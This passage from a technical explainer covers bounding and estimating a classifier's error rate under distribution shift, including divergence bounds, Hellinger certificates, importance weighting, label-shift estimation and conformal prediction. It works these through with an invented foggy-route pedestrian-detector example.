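2. By the definition of d, their disagreement on T is at most their disagreement on S plus ½d.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on S is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, with err_S(h*) + err_T(h*) as λ.

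The test set provides err_S(h), and d requires only unlabelled images. To approximate a simpler version of d, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source images from target images. The divergence is near 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and 2, the maximum, if it separates them perfectly. But λ includes an error rate on the target, so nobody can compute it without target labels. For example, if a wet lens changes what a smooth grey image means, no single classifier can do well with both wet and dry lenses. λ is then large, but nobody can tell this from the unlabelled images. The identifiability result therefore still applies, and anyone who uses the bound must assume that λ is small.

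For deep networks, the other terms alone usually raise the bound above 100%. A network that can detect fog can separate the coastal images from the test set well enough to make ½d about 0.65. If the coastal camera also leaves a faint trace in every image, a flexible network can separate the two sets completely, which makes ½d equal to 1. Choosing a simpler class H reduces d but tends to increase λ, because simple classifiers make more mistakes.

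Estimating d from finite samples adds a further term, 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled images from each side, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce. For a linear classifier on 100 features, v is 101. With 5,000 images from each side and δ = 5%, the term is 2.4, or 240 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 5 million images from each side. The VC dimension of a deep network is far larger than 101.

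Searching all pairs of networks for the largest disagreement is also infeasible. A partial search may find a value below the true divergence, and a bound that uses this value may be too low.

Later bounds have similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 bounds published between 2007 and 2021 and found that 22 contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels. None of the 25 papers calculated the full value of its bound for real data. Breitholtz and Johansson tested four bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, in experiments designed so that covariate shift held and the source covered the whole target. In their basic form, all four bounds exceeded 100% error.

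Some of the bounds became useful after a change in how they account for training. These bounds loosen as a network's final weights get further from a starting guess, so Breitholtz and Johansson moved the guess closer by first training briefly on part of the data. Of the bounds they could estimate fully, the tightest then came from weighting the source examples. The bounds need this distance term because they use the training data as evidence. A separate test set, like the one in the invented example, removes the need for it when bounding the source error but leaves d and λ unchanged.

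Rosenfeld and Garg raise two further objections to bounds like Ben-David's. Such a bound covers every classifier in H, but the operator needs a figure for only one. It also allows for the worst possible labels, although real labels aren't chosen to defeat a particular classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that if they were, accuracy in new conditions would be exactly 0%. Their own method searches for a single alternative classifier that disagrees with the one in use, and it needs an assumption about how that alternative compares with the true labels.

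### Worst-case bounds over a ball

Another approach leaves the target unspecified. The analyst chooses a radius ρ and calculates the highest error rate under any distribution within distance ρ of the source S. These distributions form a ball around S. The resulting guarantee, called a certificate, holds for every target in the ball, including targets in which the labels have changed.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, calculate certificates for the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no inputs. They represent each distribution as a vector of length one whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities. If two distributions are at distance ρ, the angle b between their vectors satisfies cos b = 1 − ρ². The source error rate also corresponds to an angle, a,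 with sin² a = err(S). A shift of angle b can turn the vector towards the errors by at most b, so for any target in the ball

err(T) ≤ sin²(a + b), as long as a + b is at most 90°.

This is a shorter form of their formula for classification error. At zero distance, it equals the source error rate. For the coast, ρ is 0.53, so a is 8.1°, b is 43.9° and the bound is sin²(52.0°), or 62%.

| Measure of the shift (invented data) | Coastal route | Bound | Dense-fog variant | Bound |
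|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.65 | 67% | 0.68 | 70% |
| Hellinger | 0.53 | 62% | 0.56 | 67% |
| Chi-squared | 8.9 | 44% | infinite | none |
| Largest ratio w | 14 | 28% | infinite | none |

The chi-squared distance and the largest ratio give no bound for the variant, because both divide by the probability of dense fog in the source, which is zero. The other two measures still give one, because they already allow for an error on every image of a new kind.

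The Hellinger certificate needs only the average and variance of the errors on the test set, so it works for a network of any size. Weber and colleagues computed it for a large classifier on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and report the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on a set of small photographs and a set of restaurant and shop reviews. The actual error rates stayed clearly below the certificates. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the Hellinger ball also contains many shifts other than changes in class frequency.

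In another of their experiments, the error rate came close to the worst case. They coloured handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 red, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. The network relied on colour, so it failed on digits with the colours swapped. If a fraction s of the digits has swapped colours and the source error is zero, the certificate equals s, which is also the error rate of a network that gets every swapped digit wrong. The example is artificial, but it is a reason not to dismiss worst-case bounds as too pessimistic. A pedestrian detector that relied on dry pavements could fail in the same way in rain.

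Hellinger and total-variation distances treat any two different images as equally different. If every image became 1% darker, either distance could jump to its maximum even though a person would barely notice the change. **Wasserstein distance** measures how far the images have moved. It is the smallest average distance between paired images, over all ways of pairing source images with target images. A bound based on it also requires a limit on how quickly the classifier's output can change as an image changes. For deep networks, the known limits are usually so loose that the bound is vacuous.

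Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid this by adding randomness to the input. Before classifying an image, their system multiplies its red, green and blue intensities by random factors. Two images that differ only slightly in colour then produce nearly the same range of randomised images, so the classifier's average accuracy on them must be similar. If the random factors follow a bell curve with spread σ, measured in doublings of intensity, and the target's colours differ from the source's by ε doublings on average, accuracy falls by at most erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. This bound is 4 percentage points when ε is a tenth of σ, 20 when it is half of σ, and 38 when the two are equal.

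On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a version that keeps one randomly chosen colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. The guarantee applies to the classifier with randomised inputs, not to the original one, and it assumes that changing the colours never changes the correct label. It also requires changes that add up, so that two in a row equal one larger change. Fog densities add in the simple optical model, so a certificate for fog density seems possible in principle. However, the system would need to know the distance to everything in the picture to add the random fog. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

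### Choosing the radius

A certificate has the form "if the target is within ρ of the source, the error rate is at most U", and the choice of ρ largely determines U. For a classifier with a 2.0% source error rate, a Hellinger radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 8%, 0.2 gives 17% and 0.3 gives 29%. An engineer who needs a bound below 10% can get one by choosing 0.1, and the labelled test set cannot show that 0.1 is too small.

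Unlabelled target images are of limited help. Under covariate shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, so in principle the operator could estimate it from images alone, but Weber and colleagues call this largely an open problem for realistic data. If the labels have changed too, part of the distance cannot be estimated without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg object more generally to bounds that assume a precise model of the shift, because it is difficult or impossible to tell how badly real data violate the model.

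The radius is easiest to defend when it is defined over factors that people can name and measure. Weber and colleagues show that under label shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the class frequencies before and after the shift. The same formula applies to weather if the distribution of images within each weather type stays the same. A radius of 0.1 then covers a rise in fog from 5% of images to 13%, and a radius of 0.3 covers a rise to 37%. An engineer can compare those shares with years of weather records, and the operator can check them in service, but neither check is possible with a radius given only as a number.

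Once engineers have named the factor, they can also take the worst case over that factor alone instead of over the Hellinger ball. The classifier does worse in light fog than in clear weather, so its overall error rate under any mix of the two cannot exceed its rate in light fog, for which the Clopper-Pearson bound is 14.2%. This is far below the 62% from the Hellinger ball, which also includes shifts unrelated to weather.

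For dense fog, engineers can put an upper bound only on its share of the images. If visibility records support a bound of 10%, then a classifier that is wrong on every dense-fog image has an error rate of at most 0.9 × 14.2% + 10%, or about 23%, on the whole route. This bound still depends on the assumption that light fog on the coast is like light fog in the test set. It also leaves out every factor nobody thought to name, such as dew on the lens.

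## Reweighting the labelled test set to match new conditions

Weather records for the coastal route show that conditions there are 30% clear and 70% light fog, so an operator who has them does not need to guard against every possible mix of weather. Reweighting recalculates the test set's error rate with clear and foggy images weighted in those proportions, so that labelled images stand in for unlabelled coastal images.

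### The weighting identity

Under covariate shift, e(x), the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x, is the same in both places, so

err(T) = Σ P_T(x) e(x) = Σ P_S(x) · [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] · e(x) = E_S[w(x) ℓ].

The middle step multiplies and divides by P_S(x), which works only if P_S(x) is above zero wherever P_T(x) is. The result is an average over the source, so the analyst can estimate it from the test set by multiplying each image's error by its weight, adding up the products and dividing by the number of images. Statisticians call this **importance weighting**, and pollsters make a similar correction when their sample contains too few young voters.

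The coastal weights are the same ratios as in the chi-squared bound, 0.316 for clear images and 14 for light fog, so the estimate is

(142 × 0.316 + 58 × 14) / 10,000 = (45 + 812) / 10,000 = 8.6%.

This matches the estimate from the 500 labelled coastal images but uses none of their labels. Because the weights depend only on the weather, the calculation requires only that the error rate within each type of weather be the same on the coast as in the test set, which is a weaker condition than full covariate shift.

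The estimate is less precise than is usual for 10,000 images, because 58 foggy images account for 95% of it. A common summary of the precision is the **effective sample size**, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 1,010 here. It equals n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared distance of 8.9 between the route and the test set. Even 1,010 overstates the precision, because the errors fall mostly on the heavily weighted images. The standard error is 1.0 percentage point, the same as from labelling about 780 randomly chosen coastal images. The approximate 95% upper bound is 8.6 + 1.645 × 1.0, or 10.2%. Clopper-Pearson bounds for each type of weather, at 97.5% confidence each, avoid the normal approximation and combine to give an upper bound of just under 11%.

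### Charging for inputs the test set lacks

In the dense-fog variant, the weights fall to 0.28 and 12.6, and no test image represents the 10% of the route in dense fog. The weighted sum is now 7.7%, which is the error rate for the whole route only if the classifier never errs in dense fog. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which brings the estimate back to 8.6% and assumes that dense fog is no harder than the rest of the route.

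To bound the error rate, the operator has to count every dense-fog image as an error. The bound is then 0.9 × 10.2% + 10%, or about 19%, and more than half of it comes from dense fog. The operator can reduce the 10% term by labelling some dense-fog images, keeping the car off the road in dense fog, or relying on simulated dense fog.

The average of the true weights over the source equals the share of the target that the source can represent. An average below 1 therefore shows that some target inputs are missing from the source. In the variant, the average is 0.9. Rescaling the weights to average 1 removes this evidence.

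### Bounds for heavily weighted errors

Hoeffding's inequality also avoids the bell curve, but a weighted score can be anything from 0 to 14, so the margin is 14 times as wide as for an unweighted count. The bound for the coast is about 26%. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, use Bernstein's inequality instead, which takes the variance of the scores into account. Write M for the largest weight, d₂ for the source average of w², and êrr for the weighted estimate. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

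err(T) ≤ êrr + 2M ln(1/α)/(3n) + √(2 d₂ ln(1/α)/n).

For the coast, M is 14 and d₂ is 9.9, and the terms are 8.6%, 0.3% and 7.7%, or 16.5% in total. The last term is large because d₂ allows for an error on every image. A sharper case of the same theorem relies on w²ℓ being at most M times wℓ, which means the average of w²ℓ is at most M · err(T). Replacing d₂ with M · err(T) and solving for err(T) gives a bound of 12.0%.

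Often the weights have no maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and means only 0.05 apart. Their ratio grows without limit, but the huge weights occur only where both curves have little data, so d₂ stays finite and the method still works. A target much broader than the source causes more trouble. Cortes and colleagues show that for bell curves d₂ is finite only if the source's spread is more than about 0.71 times the target's. If the target is ten times as broad, a few extreme source points outweigh all the others. A test set from one calm summer could have the same problem if the car drives all year.

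### Finding weights for images

Weather records do not capture every difference between a route and a test set. Without a record of the relevant difference, the weights have to come from the images, whose probabilities nobody knows. Estimating P_S(x) and P_T(x) separately works poorly for high-dimensional data, so most methods estimate their ratio directly, as Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mandoline*.

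A common way is to train a second classifier to tell source images from target images. If c(x) is its probability that image x comes from the target, and it learned from n_S source and n_T target images, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) · n_S/n_T.

Of the 10,000 test images and 5,000 coastal images combined, 4,000 show light fog, and 3,500 of those are from the coast. A classifier that responds only to fog would therefore give each light-fog image a probability c of 0.875 of being coastal. The odds, c/(1 − c), are 7, and multiplying them by 10,000/5,000 recovers the weight of 14.

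Engineers usually fit this classifier to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a trained network summarises its inputs. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) fits it by logistic regression to reweight labelled recordings. Other methods choose weights that make the average source features match the target's, or fit the ratio by least squares. The accuracy of the weights depends on the quality of the features. On synthetic data with known ratios, *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) reports a near-perfect fit (R² of at least 0.99) for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but an R² as low as 0.77 for SigLIP, a similar model.

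**Too little overlap.** A flexible classifier may find differences that have nothing to do with errors. Suppose again that the coastal camera leaves a faint trace in every image, but that 1% of the test images also carry it. The true weights are zero for the other 99%, which leaves about 100 images, five of them foggy, and an effective sample size of about 10. Each error in fog adds 14 percentage points to the estimate. If no test image carries the trace, every weight is zero and so is the estimated error rate. In a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues, a rare, irrelevant feature like this made the classifier-based estimate worse than no adjustment.

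**Errors in the weights.** If the analyst uses estimated weights ŵ, the estimate is off by E_S[(ŵ − w)ℓ] on average. Only images that the classifier gets wrong contribute to this error, and on the coast nearly all of their weight comes from foggy images. A fog weight of 12.6 instead of 14 would lower the estimate from 8.6% to 7.8%. The bounds so far don't allow for this error because they treat the weights as exact. Much existing work assumes that the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). Weighted conformal prediction uses the same ratio and has the same difficulty.

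Analysts often clip the weights, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit itself, so that a few images cannot dominate the estimate. With a limit of 5 and weights rescaled to average 1, fog counts for 45% of the coastal route instead of 70%. The estimate drops to 6.1%, and the effective sample size rises to about 2,250. The clipped estimate looks more precise but is less accurate. It is too low because the classifier does worst on the images whose weights were cut. Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from estimation error. In their test on artificial data, capping the largest 1% of weights made a trained classifier worse.

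A valid bound would count all the clipped weight as errors, as with dense fog. Without rescaling, the clipped estimate is 3.3% and the missing weight is 45%, so counting that weight as errors raises the figure to about 48%. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a smoother alternative, the relative density ratio, which adds a fraction of the target distribution to the denominator. With a fraction of one tenth, no weight can exceed 10. The coastal estimate is then 6.4% after rescaling, so this method also gives up some accuracy for stability.

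### Slices that people name

In Mandoline, users specify which differences matter by writing slicing functions, which are short rules or metadata lookups that return yes or no for each input, such as whether a picture is blurry. The weights depend only on these results, so a trace left by the camera has no effect if no slicing function checks for it.

Ten yes-or-no slices have 1,024 combinations, too many to estimate the frequency of each reliably from a small test set. Mandoline therefore models the logarithm of the weight as a sum, with one term for each slice and one for each pair that the user marks as related. It chooses the terms that bring the reweighted source closest to the target. Users can also specify how often a slicing function gives the wrong answer, and the method corrects for those errors.

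In one experiment, which resembles the coastal example, Chen and colleagues tested networks that label faces as male or female. Blurry pictures made up 1% of the source set and 30% of the target set. One network was right on 97.5% of the sharp pictures and 91% of the blurry ones. Estimates of target accuracy were off by 1.74 percentage points on average when they simply reused the source accuracy. Weights from a classifier trained to distinguish source from target pictures reduced that error to 0.53 points, and weights from a single slice for blur reduced it to 0.16.

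Slices do not always give the more accurate estimate. On a set of online comments, the classifier-based weights came within 0.03 points of the true accuracy and Mandoline within 0.12. The choice of slices can also matter more than the method. In a hard test on whether one sentence follows from another, using one slice gave an average estimation error of 16.9 points. Adding three more slices reduced it to 5.9, and adding the classifier-based weights as a further slice reduced it to 0.6. The source set in that test included 1% of the difficult data, so the method had some relevant labels to reweight.

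A property that nobody named can bias the result. Suppose the light fog in the test set is half thin and half thick, with error rates of 6.0% and 17.2%, which average to 11.6%. If 80% of the coastal light fog is thick, the error rate there is 15.0% in light fog and 10.9% overall, above the 10.2% bound. The theorem behind Mandoline includes a term for such hidden changes, which would add 42 points here, but calculating it requires knowing about the thickness. An operator with visibility readings for both sets could make thickness a slice and remove this bias without any new labels.

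### When the class frequencies change

Under label shift, the weights are P_T(y)/P_S(y), which depend on the label instead of the image. The target error rate is again the average of weight times error. The target labels are missing, so P_T(y) must be estimated from the classifier's outputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) do this with **black-box shift estimation**, which needs only those outputs and works even if the classifier is inaccurate.

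The coastal example does not say how many images contain pedestrians, so some further invented figures are needed. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test images contain one. The classifier misses 110 of these and raises 90 false alarms on the other 9,000, which makes the same 200 errors. The confusion matrix C gives the share of the test set in each combination:

| Classifier's output | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
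|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| "No pedestrian" | 0.011 | 0.891 |

Outside a school at closing time, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" on 27.4% of images. Each class looks the same as before under label shift, so the classifier still detects 89% of pedestrians and still raises false alarms on 1% of the other images. If w₁ and w₀ are the weights for images with and without a pedestrian, then

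0.089 w₁ + 0.009 w₀ = 0.274
0.011 w₁ + 0.891 w₀ = 0.726.

Solving the two equations, which is the same as inverting C, gives w₁ = 3 and w₀ = 0.78, so pedestrians have risen from 10% of images to 30%. The error rate is 0.011 × 3 + 0.009 × 0.78, or 4.0%, twice the error rate on the test set. With 5,000 unlabelled images from the school, the approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.6%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 110 misses.

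With two classes, inverting C means dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.88 here. If these rates were 60% and 40%, the divisor would be 0.2 and any sampling error would be magnified fivefold. If they were equal, the outputs would carry no information about the class frequencies and C would have no inverse. The general error bound of Lipton and colleagues shows the same effect, because it grows as the smallest singular value of C shrinks. Sampling error can also make the estimated weight for a rare class negative, in which case they set the weight to zero. Their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs created the shift by resampling the classes, so the label-shift assumption held by design.

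Fog breaks the assumption, and the method can then underestimate the error rate. Suppose pedestrians still appear in 10% of images, but the classifier now detects only 45% of them. It outputs "pedestrian" on 5.4% of images. The method treats the drop as a fall in the number of pedestrians and estimates that only 5% of images contain one. The true error rate is 6.4%, but the method estimates 1.5%, which is lower than the error rate on the test set.

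### Mixed causes and faulty sensors

Fog can also reduce the number of people outdoors, so class frequencies change along with the weather. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) extends reweighting to cases in which the label and a few features shift together. The method still requires the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few features, to stay fixed.

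A faulty sensor is a different problem because it changes the record of the scene, not the scene itself. Leest and colleagues combined both kinds of change in an experiment on customers of a music service. When the mix of customers changed and a fault erased half the activity records, the F1 score estimated by importance weighting was off by 0.11, and the estimate from the method designed for distorted records was off by 0.36. The estimate that assumed nothing had changed was off by only 0.06.

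Their remedy, **counterfactual model testing**, reproduces each change separately on data with labels. For a camera with dew on its lens, the steps would be:

1. Find out from a sensor or inspection how often the fault occurs, say in 20% of coastal images.
2. Apply the same blur to a random 20% of the test images, keep their labels, and run the classifier on them.
3. Reweight the results with information that the fault cannot affect, such as a weather station's records. Weather inferred from the images would count some of the dew as fog.

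Suppose blur raises the classifier's error rate from 1.5% to 5% in clear weather and from 11.6% to 30% in light fog. If 20% of images are blurred, the average error rates are 2.2% in clear weather and 15.3% in light fog, and the weighted estimate for the coast is 11.4%. Without blur, the estimate would be 8.6%, so cleaning the lens would reduce the error rate by 2.8 percentage points. The 11.4% estimate and the 2.8-point reduction both depend on the artificial blur having the same effect as real dew.

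The combined method usually gave the best estimates in the experiments. With missing values in the customer records, its accuracy estimate was off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for weighting alone and 13.5 for the unadjusted test score. When the activity records were one or two weeks out of date, weighting alone gave a worse F1 estimate than no adjustment (off by 0.17 compared with 0.11), while the combined method was off by 0.08. There were exceptions, such as loan defaults with missing values, where the unadjusted F1 score was closest.

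These results are for tabular data, not images, and in the main tests the method was given the correct list of simulated faults. In another test with four simultaneous faults, the average error fell with each additional fault included in the list it was given. In a twelve-week example, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause.

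### Which assumptions the data can check

Unlabelled images can be used to show that label shift does not hold. If it does hold and the class weights are right, the reweighted test images should resemble the target images in every feature, and Lipton and colleagues suggest a statistical test for this. In the fog example, the reweighted test images would still be mostly clear while the new ones were grey, so the test would flag the false estimate of 1.5%. Passing the test does not prove that an estimate is right, because the two bell curves that gave error rates of 15.9% and 26.0% would pass it exactly, whichever rate was true.

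Unlabelled target images can refute only one part of the covariate shift assumption, the requirement that the source could also produce them. Comparing reweighted source features with target features can show that the weights are wrong, but not that P(y | x) has changed. Gaps in the source's support are easy to find when the missing condition is recorded, as dense fog is. In raw images, a classifier trained to tell source from target suggests a gap if it is nearly always certain, but it may be detecting dense fog or a harmless trace left by the camera.

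Only labelled images from the coast can show whether the classifier's error rate in light fog is the same there as in the test set. Suppose the operator labels 100 light-fog images from the coast. If the true error rate is 11.6%, as in the test set, the classifier would make 18 or more errors less than 5% of the time, so a count that high is evidence that the rate is different on the coast. This check would detect a true rate of 20% about 73% of the time, but a rate of 14% less than 20% of the time.

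## Conformal prediction and its guarantee under shift

Reweighting gives one error rate for a whole route, but a car has to act on each image as it arrives, so it also helps to know which labels could easily be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, replaces the single label with a **prediction set**, a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For the pedestrian classifier, the set can be "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or both. The probability that the set contains the true label is its **coverage**, and the probability that it does not is its miscoverage. The sets can also be used to bound the error rate.

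### Building a prediction set

The usual version, **split conformal prediction**, needs a trained classifier and n labelled images that played no part in its training, the calibration set. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits image x badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for every calibration image, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
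3. Choose an acceptable miscoverage α. The threshold q is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new image, put every label with a score of at most q in the set.

Suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85, and α is 20%. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and a label enters the set if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 40%. An image rated 95% "no pedestrian" gets only that label, while an image rated 55% "pedestrian" and 45% "no pedestrian" gets both.

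The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. The new image's true label also has a score, which is unknown, so there are ten scores in all. If the ten images are **exchangeable**, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten positions. The set leaves out the true label only if the new score is above 0.60, in ninth or tenth place, and the probability of that is 2 in 10. The same argument gives a coverage of at least 1 − α for any n and α. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adds that coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when no scores are tied.

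This argument holds even for a poor classifier, which gets the same coverage with larger sets. If n is too small, the position in step 3 is greater than n, and the set has to contain every label. For 99% coverage, this happens with fewer than 99 calibration images.

The method also works when the component estimates a number. For the distance to the vehicle ahead, the score can be the size of the error in metres, and the set is then the estimate plus or minus q.

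Splitting off a calibration set uses labeled images that could have gone into training. Full conformal prediction avoids this, but it refits the model for every candidate label of every new image. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, make this practical by first discarding unlikely labels with a conformal step that needs little compute, then refitting only a simple final layer. This adds about 30 milliseconds per image on ImageNet. Their guarantee still requires exchangeability, so the method doesn't help when conditions change.

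### What the guarantee averages over

The coverage of 1 − α is an average over calibration sets as well as images. An operator has only one calibration set, and the threshold computed from it may be too low by chance. With 100 calibration images and an intended coverage of 90%, the achieved coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu warn that it may be closer to 85%. With 10,000 images and an intended coverage of 99%, the standard deviation is 0.1 points.

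Average coverage over all images can also hide lower coverage in one weather condition or class. For the invented test set with α = 1%, the threshold is the 9,901st of the 10,000 scores, so 99 test images have prediction sets without the true label. Suppose 64 of these images are clear and 35 show light fog. Coverage is then 99.3% in clear weather but only 93.0% in fog. If 60 of the 99 images show pedestrians, and the test set has 1,000 pedestrian images, the prediction sets omit the true label for 6% of pedestrian images.

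*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. It has 90% coverage, but the covered cases are all ones the model already gets right. Ideally, coverage would be 1 − α for every possible image, but without strong assumptions, no method can guarantee this unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

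Engineers can get the guarantee for specific groups by calibrating each one separately. With the 500 light-fog images alone, the threshold is the 496th score, and coverage in light fog is at least 99% on average over calibration sets. If light fog looks the same on the coast, this guarantee also holds there, whatever the mix of weather. Dense fog has no calibration images, so every prediction set for it has to contain both labels.

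### From coverage to an error rate

Add the classifier's top label to any set that lacks it, which can only raise coverage. Now suppose the classifier is wrong on an image. Either the set leaves out the true label, or it contains both the true label and the wrong top label, and so has at least two labels. Therefore

err(T) ≤ P_T[the set leaves out the true label] + P_T[the set has more than one label].

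The operator can estimate the second term without labels by counting the sets that contain both labels. In the invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.80, so that a set contains both labels whenever the classifier is no more than 80% sure. On the coastal route, this happens for 700 of the 5,000 images, or 14%. If miscoverage on the coast is 1%, the error rate there is at most 1% + 14% = 15%. Allowing for sampling error in both terms raises this bound to about 16%.

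On the test set, the same sum is an upper bound on the error rate, so it can never be lower than the rate found by counting errors. If 3.2% of the test images get both labels, the sum is 4.2%, compared with a measured error rate of 2.0%. The advantage of the sum is that its second term can respond to new conditions without new labels. On the coast, that term rises from 3.2% to 14% because the classifier is less confident in fog.

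The first term, a miscoverage of 1%, is not guaranteed on the coast, because coastal images are not exchangeable with the test images. If coverage within each type of weather is the same as in the test set, miscoverage on the coast is 0.3 × 0.7% + 0.7 × 7.0% = 5.1%, and the sum should be 19% instead of 15%. The 15% is still above the 8.6% error rate that reweighting gives, but the guarantee does not ensure this. It happens because the sum counts all 700 two-label images as errors, and the classifier gets only about a quarter of them wrong.

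A confidently wrong classifier removes the slack in the bound. In the dense-fog variant, suppose the classifier is sure that all 500 grey images show no pedestrian. Each image then gets a single label, so the share of two-label sets falls to 12.6% and the supposed bound falls from 15% to 13.6%, even though the route may be far more dangerous. To repair the bound, the operator has to re-establish a known miscoverage rate in the new conditions.

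### Weighting the scores

Tibshirani and colleagues do this for covariate shift with the importance weights w(x) that also correct an error count. For a new image x, calibration score i gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

and the remaining share, w(x) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to an imaginary score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α. In the original proof, each of the n + 1 images was equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given image is the new one is proportional to its weight, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The guarantee requires the true weights and a source that covers the whole target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift in the same way.

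Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five features. They created a shift by resampling the data with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with an intended coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the true values without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by logistic regression or random forests raised it to 91.0%. Weighting also made coverage vary more between repetitions, by about the amount expected from the smaller effective sample size. Weights would be much harder to estimate for images than for these five features.

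On the coast, each light-fog image in the test set has a weight of 14, which is 0.14% of the total. The imaginary score takes another 0.14% when the new image is foggy, so for 99% coverage at most six foggy test images can score above the threshold. The guarantee then depends on a handful of images, and the threshold has to rise. If this increased the share of two-label sets from 14% to 26%, the error bound would be 27%, far above the 10.2% from applying the same weights to the errors. Reweighting the errors is therefore better for a single figure about the route. The prediction sets are useful if the car can act on them, for example by slowing down when it gets both labels.

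The imaginary score is a useful safeguard. If the new image's own weight is above about 100, its share exceeds 1%, and the set contains both labels regardless of the classifier's output. An image unlike anything in the test set should have a weight this large, provided that the weight estimation method detects the difference and nobody has capped the weights at a lower value.

The weighted guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Dobriban and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), that miscoverage is at most α with a probability of, say, 95% over the choice of calibration images. Without a shift, this is the Clopper-Pearson bound applied to miscoverage, and the threshold may leave out the true label on at most 83 of the 10,000 test images instead of 99.

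For covariate shift, the method turns the source images into a sample from the target distribution by keeping each one with probability w(x) divided by the largest weight. In the invented example, this keeps all 500 foggy images and about 214 of the 9,500 clear ones, so the sample is 70% foggy and 30% clear. At most two of these 714 images may score above the threshold. If the weights are known only to lie within certain ranges, the method's guarantee holds even for the worst weights in those ranges. Unlike the earlier bounds, this allows for errors in the weights, but the ranges must contain the true weights.

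### Allowing for a shift nobody can describe

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't assume any particular kind of shift. They fix a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration image in advance and calculate how much coverage a shift can cost. If the images are independent and dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distribution of image i and that of the new image, then

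loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ(2 − dᵢ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

With equal weights, this bounds how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction can lose. On the coast, d is 0.65 for every test image, so coverage could fall by as much as 88 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee from 99% to 11%. The bound is nearly vacuous here because it allows for every change of that size, including changes in the labels.

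Weighting recent data more heavily is more useful for slow drift. Suppose an operator labels 100 images a day and the distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day. Calibrating on a full year of images with equal weights could lower coverage by up to 32 percentage points. If each day's images get 10% less weight than the next day's, the drop is at most 2 points. Barber and colleagues illustrate this with records of electricity use in Australia, where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the intended 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

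The weights of Tibshirani and colleagues depend on what is in each image and correct for a known shift. Barber and colleagues fix their weights before looking at the images, to limit how much an unknown shift can weaken the guarantee. If there is no shift, the fixed weights keep the exact guarantee, whereas weights estimated from the data do not.

Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the scores. A faint trace left by a new camera could make d equal to 1 for the images without affecting the scores. However, computing these scores requires the true labels, so an operator without target labels can't measure how far the scores have shifted.

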